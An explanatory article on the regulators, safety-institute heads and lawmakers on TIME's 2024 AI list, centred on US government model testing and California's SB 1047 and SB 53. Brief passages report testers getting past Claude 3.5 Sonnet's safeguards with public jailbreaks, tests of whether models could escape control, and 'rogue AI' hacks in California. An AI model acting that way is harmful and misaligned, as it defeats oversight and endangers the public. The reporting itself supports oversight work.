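# The Shapers of TIME's 2024 AI list: regulators, safety institute heads, advocates and litigators

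## The list and the people named in it

TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people whom the magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence. The first edition appeared in September 2023 and the second on 5 September 2024. The list has four sections: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. In 2024, 40 of the 100 were chief executives, founders or co-founders, according to TIME's press release (2024). Many of the others were trying to set limits on what AI companies did, including a US cabinet secretary, a competition regulator, officials who test AI models, campaigners and a litigator. TIME listed most of the officials as Shapers.

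They had little AI law to work with. The European Union's AI Act, which *Thierry Breton* (Serhan, 2024) calls the world's first AI law, had come into force only in August 2024. The United States had no federal AI regulation, so policy there rested on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for judging their risks.

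### How TIME chose, and what the sections meant

TIME's editors and reporters asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for nominations, according to the press release. In his introduction to the list, editor-in-chief Sam Jacobs wrote that a team under Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed interviewed its sources and consulted members of the 2023 list, looking for "the best new additions" (TIME, 2024). Neither text gives criteria or a way of measuring influence. The AI industry had a say in which of its overseers counted as influential, since industry leaders were among the nominators.

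Because TIME preferred newcomers, 91 of the 100 people named in 2024 had not been on the 2023 list. The few who returned were mostly heads of large AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with the researcher Yoshua Bengio. An official who dropped off the list in 2024 had therefore not necessarily lost influence.

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) has 15 Leaders and 25 Innovators. Wu (2024), writing for the trade site BTW Media, counted 24 Thinkers and 36 Shapers, which makes the Shapers the largest group.

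TIME did not define the four labels, and they do not match people's jobs. Two of the most powerful regulators on the list were not Shapers. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, was an Innovator. Zhuang Rongwen, head of China's internet regulator, was a Leader, as was Mark Zuckerberg. Sasha Luccioni, who led climate work at the AI company Hugging Face, was also a Leader, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was neither a Leader nor an Innovator.

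The same reader would miss Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, whom TIME listed as a Thinker. Kak thinks AI strengthens the hold of a few large technology firms, so oversight should address corporate power, including business models and the use of personal data, as well as the behaviour of particular models. TIME's *Amba Kak* (2024) reports that her institute has also called for a regulator of new AI models similar to the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and another member of the list, gave Jacobs a similar warning, and he acknowledges in his introduction that a few technology giants had gained "outsize influence".

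### The overseers among the Shapers

Eight of the Shapers held public posts involved in AI oversight. The table lists each person's post in September 2024 and the kind of power it carried.

| Name | Post | Body | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo | Secretary of Commerce | US Department of Commerce | Enforce: restricts chip exports and collects compulsory reports from developers of the most powerful models. Also funds chip factories and negotiates voluntary commitments |
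| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the standards agency NIST | Test and advise: examines models and writes guidance, without power to compel companies |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | UK AI Safety Institute | Test: examines models to which companies grant access |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advise: counsels the president and coordinates policy |
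| Martin Heinrich | Senator for New Mexico | US Senate | Make law: writes bills and votes on them |
| Thierry Breton | Commissioner for the internal market | European Commission | Make law: the Commission proposes EU laws and helps to negotiate them |
| Sarah Cardell | Chief executive | UK Competition and Markets Authority | Enforce: investigates mergers and unfair market behaviour |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | United Nations | Advise: coordinates governments, companies and civil society |

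Kelly is the only head of an AI safety institute in the table. Leung held a technical post at the British institute but did not run it. No head of any other safety institute appears among the Leaders, the Innovators or the officials TIME highlighted in its press release.

Only some of these people could make a company do anything. Raimondo could, though her strongest power was over chips rather than directly over AI developers. Her department restricted semiconductor sales to China and handed out billions of dollars to expand chip manufacturing in the United States. She expected the country to make about a fifth of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030, up from none. Her power over American AI developers was narrower. Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a national-security law, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government, including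 on their safety test results, and her department collected the reports. TIME's *Gina Raimondo* (2024) credits the administration, under her leadership, with securing voluntary commitments on safety and security from many leading companies, and Raimondo with a central part in setting up the US AISI. She told the magazine that the best protection for national security was for the United States to keep its lead, and that the real remedy for abuses of AI was technology.

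Cardell had firmer powers over companies. The competition authority she led was using its merger powers to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. TIME's *Sarah Cardell* (2024) notes that a new law, due to take effect in 2025, would let it set rules of conduct for technology firms and penalise those that broke them. Because these powers came from competition law, Cardell could act against a deal that reduced consumers' choices but had no general authority to stop the release of a dangerous model.

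Breton and Heinrich worked on the law itself. Breton had helped steer the AI Act through its final negotiations. Heinrich, who co-founded the Senate's AI Caucus in 2019, had co-written several AI bills, as Chow (2024) describes in *Martin Heinrich*. A senator shares lawmaking power with 99 colleagues, the House of Representatives and the president, and a bill binds nobody until it becomes law.

#### Testing by consent

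The two safety institutes had expertise, and Britain's also had early access to models, but that access depended on the companies. TIME's *Matt Clifford*, a profile of the man who led the negotiations at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes how nine AI companies agreed there to let government institutes test their models before public release. The agreement was voluntary, and the institutes had no legal power to compel the companies to cooperate.

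Leung had left OpenAI in October 2023, at a large cut in pay, to build up the British institute's technical work. Her main task was to design tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The institute was also developing more speculative tests of whether a model could escape its designers' control. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Jade Leung* that by September 2024 the institute had completed two pre-release tests of new models, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leung wanted a body outside the companies, representing the public, to decide how AI systems are governed. Her institute was outside the companies and had technical skill, but it could test a new model early only because the developer gave it access, and a test result did not by itself oblige anyone to delay a release.

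#### Advice from the White House and the United Nations

Prabhakar showed President Biden ChatGPT about six months before he signed the executive order, and Booth (2024), in *Arati Prabhakar*, suggests that the order might not have happened without that demonstration. Afterwards, her team had to make sure everyone involved kept both AI's risks and its benefits in mind. She saw AI as a field of strategic competition with China but thought the two countries could agree on some things, particularly safety standards.

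Prabhakar and Kelly defended oversight on similar grounds. Prabhakar said that consumers would not use a technology they did not trust. Kelly argued in TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation. Raimondo also wanted standards for safe development while the country tried to "out-innovate the world". This argument suits officials who need the companies' cooperation, because it gives the companies a commercial reason to accept scrutiny. It is weaker where safety and sales conflict, for instance when waiting for a test would delay a developer by months and customers would never notice the difference.

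Gill, who had spent decades in arms control, was less comfortable with voluntary arrangements. He told Pillay (2024), in *Amandeep Singh Gill*, that if commitments on AI are only voluntary, "the accountability gap increases". He also admitted that binding rules were hard to negotiate at present. He proposed a mix of binding and non-binding norms, and an international scientific panel that would publish regular, unbiased assessments of AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A 39-member UN advisory body that included Gill had recommended such assessments in December 2023.

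Gill worried about a repeat of the nuclear arms race. He thought governments had missed a chance to prevent that race in the mid-1950s and had cooperated seriously only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He took some hope from two UN resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China. Each country supported the other's resolution, and the members adopted both by consensus. He also wanted countries in the Global South to take part in governing AI, so that richer states would not decide what was good for them. His office could convene all these parties but had no power to bind them.

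#### Others on the list with a part in oversight

Several more people in the 2024 edition worked on AI oversight and were neither Leaders nor Innovators, so each was either a Shaper or a Thinker. TIME's press release names four of them without giving their sections:

- Scott Wiener, a California state senator, could make law. The legislature had just passed his AI safety bill, SB 1047, and sent it to the governor, as Senator Wiener's office announced.
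- Zhang Linghan, a law professor in China, could advise. She sat on the UN advisory body with Gill, and Pillay describes her as having led China's policy response to AI.
- Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association, a teachers' union, could campaign and bargain for its members.
- Francesca Mani, at 15 the youngest person on the list, could campaign. She began to do so after someone made sexualised fake images of her and her friends.

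The same holds for the litigator Matt Topic, the advocates Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for railways and information technology. India TV's *TIME100 AI list 2024* (2024) counts Vaishnaw among the Indian members. As a minister, he could direct government policy, but the other three had no official powers. A litigator can ask a court to order a company to pay or to change what it does, but only if a client has a legal claim that the court will hear. Advocates have to persuade someone else to act, such as an employer, a legislator or a judge.

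The Shapers included people who were not overseers, such as the Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor. Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab Cohere for AI, was probably also a Shaper. TIME numbered its profiles section by section, and its *Sara Hooker* (2024) is numbered between the profiles of Kelly and Leung. The actor Scarlett Johansson, the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee and Steve Huffman, the chief executive of Reddit, were either Shapers or Thinkers.

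### Oversight officials in other years

The 2023 Shapers included Elham Tabassi of NIST and Alondra Nelson. TIME chose Tabassi for her work on a framework that organisations can use to manage AI risks, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIST's Elham Tabassi Named in TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023). Nelson had overseen the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as head of the White House science office. The blueprint is a set of principles that TIME (2023) described as neither binding nor enforceable. The congresswoman Anna Eshoo was also on that year's list.

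The 2025 list included Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's senior official for technology (Desmarais, 2025, *The Europeans who made Time magazine's most influential people in AI*). TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), published on 27 August 2026, includes Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and acting head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Kelly's institute was later renamed. TIME listed Raman as a Leader, whereas Kelly had been a Shaper.

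The same few offices recur across the lists, represented by different people. Tabassi in 2023, Kelly in 2024 and Raman in 2026 all came from NIST or its institute. Nelson and then Prabhakar came from the White House science office, and Breton and then Virkkunen came from the European Commission. TIME prefers new people, so this is roughly what one would expect if the editors thought the offices still mattered.

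### Criticism of the selection

Most of the complaints in September 2024 concerned the omission of Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before. Herzlich (2024), in *No 'Time' for Musk*, called the omission a snub and pointed out that TIME had put Johansson on the cover. The Express Tribune reported similar objections, along with doubts on social media about Johansson, Kapoor and Brownlee, none of whom develops AI.

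The complaint about Musk is weaker than it looks, because he had been on the 2023 list, printed in the Daily Tribune, and most people on that list did not return in 2024. The Harvard Gazette's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025) mentions him alongside Altman and Zuckerberg on the 2025 list, and he was a Leader in 2026. But TIME kept Altman, Amodei and a few others in 2024 and did not explain why it dropped Musk. As for the entertainers, Johansson had been in a public dispute with OpenAI over a chatbot's voice, and BTW Media's *The 10 most surprising inclusions in TIME's AI 100 list* took her inclusion as a sign of the film industry's worry about misuse of AI. By that standard, she had a better claim to be a Shaper than some executives.

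TIME's own business interests raise a more serious question. Jacobs disclosed in his introduction that media companies "like TIME" were forming partnerships with leading AI companies to explore new business models, but he did not name TIME's partners. The technology firm Cognizant was the main sponsor of TIME's San Francisco dinner for members of the list. TIME also ran a series of talks with several of them at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, owned TIME, and Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, was one of the 25 Innovators.

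## The head of the US AI Safety Institute: Elizabeth Kelly

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), was a lawyer by training and had advised President Biden on economic policy. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed her in February 2024, TIME reported that Kelly had worked on Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning.

### Origins and resources

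Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, according to *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a 2024 interview with Kelly at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Biden had signed the executive order days earlier. Kelly said the institute focused on the most advanced systems partly because it originated in that order.

NIST, the institute's parent agency, develops measurement methods and publishes guidance, which companies mostly follow by choice. That made it a sensible home for an institute that first had to work out how to test AI models. But NIST had no power over AI developers, so the institute could not demand a model for testing or delay its release.

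The institute was also small. Kelly said senators from both parties had told her that "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million". The Washington Post had reported mould, leaks and pests in NIST's offices. Kelly nevertheless told TIME that she had the resources she needed, because the institute attracted talented people, including computer scientists, ethicists and anthropologists, and could draw on a consortium of 280 members from universities, civil society and the leading AI companies. The institute was supposed to examine models made by some of those same companies.

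### Kelly's argument

Kelly denied that safety and innovation were in tension. Her argument has three steps:

1. Safety enables trust. People have reason to rely on a system if someone has looked for its dangers.
2. Trust enables adoption. Schools, hospitals and businesses are readier to use a system they trust.
3. Adoption enables innovation. Wide use brings the benefits she hoped for, such as individualised education, new drugs and earlier detection of illness.

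The first step works only if the public can learn the test results and trusts the testers. The second step holds for cautious buyers such as hospitals, but many people use a product because it is convenient, whether or not anyone has shown it to be safe. And a company can gain trust through good marketing as well as good testing.

Kelly defined safety broadly, to include present harms such as loss of privacy and damage from synthetic content (fake images, audio and text), as well as risks to national security and public safety. Because the risks change as AI does, she saw the institute's main job as advancing the science by finding out what new models can do and what dangers follow.

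TIME also asked what a Trump presidency would mean for the institute. Kelly said AI safety was "a fundamentally bipartisan issue" and that a bill with support from both parties would give the institute a basis in law. She also said the institute was building "an enduring capacity" that would keep up with AI.

### How the testing worked

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute, working with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were voluntary, so the companies were not legally required to follow the suggestions.

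One of the first results was a joint US-UK test of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The two institutes examined it before OpenAI released it in December 2024, and gave the company their findings first. They tested whether o1 could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, and how well it could write software and do AI research. They asked the model questions and set it tasks in which it could use software tools. They then compared its scores with those of earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic to see how much more o1 could do.

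In the American cyber test, o1 solved 18 of 40 publicly available hacking challenges (45%), and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14 (35%). A gap that small is little evidence of how much more dangerous o1 would be in the hands of a real attacker. o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the earlier models had solved. The institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited, and they did not declare the model safe or unsafe.

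A month before, the institutes had published a similar report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company had released in October. The report also covered the model's safeguards. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and in most cases these worked. Other AI systems had the same weakness, and the testers could not make Anthropic fix it before release.

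### The network of institutes

Kelly also wanted safety institutes in different countries to share the work. The United States had signed a memorandum of understanding with Britain that allowed for joint tests, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it announced plans for an international network. She hoped similar tests and compatible standards would keep institutes from repeating each other's work and companies from having to meet different demands in every country.

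The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Governments and private funders promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, and the members discussed a first joint testing exercise, meant to show how institutes in different countries could get comparable results from the same model. The network could make tests more consistent, but it could not require companies to submit to them. China, the main competitor of the United States in AI, was not a member.

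### What became of the two predictions

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters recounts, removing the mandate Kelly had cited. The bill to authorise the institute had already lapsed in Congress. Kelly left in February. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models the institute had agreed to test, to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI.

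The institute outlasted the order and Kelly's tenure as director. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be industry's main point of contact in the government, according to NIST (2025). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the decision to keep the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support.

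The mission had narrowed, though. In March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff listed its focus areas in a presentation by NIST (2026): spreading the use of AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. The list omits privacy and synthetic content, the present harms in Kelly's definition, while the part of her programme closest to national security survived under both presidents.

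#### Testing under Trump

CAISI's testing expanded. In May 2026 NIST announced new CAISI agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release, although CIO Dive reports that the agency later took the announcement down. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and traces the testing process to the Biden administration.

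On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order set up classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a period in which the government can review a model before its release. One reason for the change in policy was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had limited its release in April. But taking part remained voluntary. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying that nothing in the testing section authorises a mandatory licensing or permit system, and notes that any binding rules would have to come from Congress.

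Kelly was therefore largely right that government testing could survive a change of party. She was less right about the institution that did it.

#### A centre without a permanent head

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. It reversed the decision while he was still going through the formalities of joining and appointed Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

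By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

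ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spent on its equivalent. Senators had told Kelly that the same sum was a tenth of what it should be. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

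The centre was still doing technical work. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test intended to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre. The centre therefore still had some capacity, but its role in testing models depended on presidential orders and companies' consent, much as it had in 2024. The end of published reports also weakens Kelly's first step, because tests that nobody outside government can read do little for public trust.

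### Too weak, or in the way

Many critics thought voluntary testing was too weak. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed the president's admission that AI was a real threat but said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". California Insider quotes both men. In September the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims still depended entirely on tests that companies ran themselves or bought from firms they chose. The government was also testing models, so "entirely" is too strong, but it is close to the truth for outsiders who cannot see the government's results.

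Others objected that testing gets in the way. When he renamed the institute, Lutnick said that innovators would no longer be limited by its standards. The institute's guidance was optional, so his complaint makes more sense as an objection to what might come next. According to The Next Web, AI companies opposed an earlier draft of Trump's order because they said compulsory testing would slow American innovation, put them at a disadvantage to Chinese firms that faced no such requirement, and set a precedent for government gatekeeping. The final order met these objections by keeping testing voluntary. The Next Web points out that the order's effectiveness therefore depends on which companies take part, and the least careful developers have the least reason to do so.

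The industry was not united on this. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a strategy paper calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, The Decoder reported. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the paper was most specific about preemption, the replacement of state AI laws by a federal one. The paper was much vaguer about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing, and most of what the scheme needed to work did not yet exist.

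### Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, where Kelly now works, made a similar demand eight days after OpenAI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI was advancing much faster than legislation. He wanted Trump's order to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework that Anthropic published with the essay would exempt small companies. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research (Quartz, 2026).

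Amodei returned to the subject in late November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. The second is testing. The table compares the voluntary system with his proposal, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

| | Voluntary testing | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
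| Who takes part | Companies that agree to | All developers of frontier models |
| Who tests | Government bodies | Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Biological, cyber, loss of control and other major national security risks |
| What the government can stop | Nothing | Public releases, and also training and use inside the company |

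The largest change is in the last row. A test before release comes too late to prevent harm a model does while its developer is still using it privately, for instance to help build the next model. Amodei would let the government step in at that stage. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, which would make it harder to hide problems from them.

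Amodei's main argument against relying on companies' consent is that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved perfectly, a single careless company could put the public at risk. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it applies to Anthropic's own voluntary measures, such as waiting 14 days after training a model before using it to help improve future ones. Amodei answered the worry about China by saying that the United States could regulate its own companies and keep its lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by guarding its models against theft.

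Deciding who should have the power to block releases is harder. Amodei asked for a clear administrative process so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Yet the obvious body to run the tests had an acting head, $10 million a year and staff who were answering informally to the White House. Political pressure can distort the reports of a centre that only gives advice, but if the centre could block releases, the same pressure could help one company and shut out its competitor. A law like Amodei's would need a larger and more independent agency than the one Kelly left, and would face the same shortage of reliable measurements that the Institute for Security and Technology found in OpenAI's plan.

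*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The ideas' prospects depended partly on the Democrats, who were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and had promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might work with the Democrats on AI safety.

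## Lawmakers and regulators: Scott Wiener, Martin Heinrich, Thierry Breton and Sarah Cardell

California came close to adopting binding rules for frontier models two years before Amodei asked Congress for them. Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign or veto Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, when TIME's list came out. Wiener represented San Francisco, where several of the companies he wanted to regulate were based.

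### Scott Wiener and SB 1047

Wiener told KQED that he would "love to have one unified, federal law" on AI safety, but that Congress had not come close to passing one. He also did not want to leave safety to the companies. He told Semafor that outsiders did not know exactly what the companies were doing, and that some labs took safety less seriously than others.

The bill covered a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions that another company had fine-tuned (trained further) at a cost of more than $10 million. In an interview with NPR (2024), Wiener stressed the $100 million threshold because it kept start-ups out. He said the bill was aimed at models that "frankly don't exist and won't soon", according to Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024).

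A developer's duties came in stages:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety plan.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or help to cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
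- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Developers would not have needed a state licence for their models, but would have assessed the risks themselves and defended their judgement in court if something went wrong. The attorney general could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to Legal Insurrection's *Controversial Artificial Intelligence Safety Bill Passes California Legislature*. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that only just met the cost threshold. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply, even if nobody had been harmed and no threat was imminent.

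Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The June 2024 version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to set and enforce safety standards, Axios reported. In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener dropped the division and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care".

#### The fight over the bill

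Senator Wiener's office said he called the bill "light touch" because it put into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported it. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it in a letter to Newsom four days after TIME's list came out, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's argument is a good one against companies that said they were already doing the tests. But a promise is much easier to make when no court can enforce it, and "reasonable care" had no settled meaning for AI models.

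In a letter written by the start-up investor Y Combinator, around 140 founders of AI start-ups warned that SB 1047 could "gravely harm" California's ability to keep its AI talent. Few of them would ever have trained a model large enough to fall under the bill. Their better objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot recall a published model or control what others do with it, yet under the bill it could remain responsible for versions that others had modified cheaply. Large companies might then stop publishing their models, which would hurt start-ups that build on them. Supporters could reply that a developer should think hard before irreversibly publishing a model that could help someone kill many people.

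The bill's opponents included OpenAI and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. A week before TIME put Wiener on its list, it ran an opinion piece, *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (2024), that called enacting the bill "a grave mistake".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. A smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, wrote that the veto echoed the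 industry's warnings about stifling the AI boom. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in overseeing "massive corporations".

Newsom had a point about size. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and was built on a training run that reportedly cost less than $6 million in computing. But the law Newsom signed a year after the veto also covers models based on the amount of computing used to train them, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

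#### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts to advise him. In July 2025 Wiener used its recommendations to turn another bill, SB 53, into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

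| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban on release. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
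| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and then follow it, so a company can comply by following a weak plan. The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties. Publishing the plans is still useful because outsiders can compare them, and a company that breaks its own plan now breaks the law.

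Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the loss of safety and liability provisions to industry lobbying. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed the law's protection for employees who report dangers. The final text protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

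#### The law's first year

SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI in California, including one involving OpenAI. Wiener called the gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model acted without a user's request in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. That wording might have covered the hacks, though a company could have disputed how much the risk had risen.

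SB 53 did not require outside audits, but California has since partly brought them back. In 2026 Newsom signed laws that his office described as the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). Other states have followed California's approach. New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier models covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a Washington think tank. Ziosi and 12 co-authors argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

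#### Attempts to override state laws

The first serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Wiener called the order "outrageous" and said SB 53 would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

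Two drafts in Congress in 2026 offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one in the House. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 looks like such a law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

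The Senate draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. That is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. For someone who wants strict oversight, the Senate version could therefore be worth the loss of state laws, while the House version would mostly replace one set of disclosure rules with another and stop states from going further.

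Wiener will soon be able to vote on such bills. In November 2026 San Francisco elected him to Pelosi's seat in Congress, which she leaves in January. He beat Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

### Martin Heinrich and the Senate roadmap

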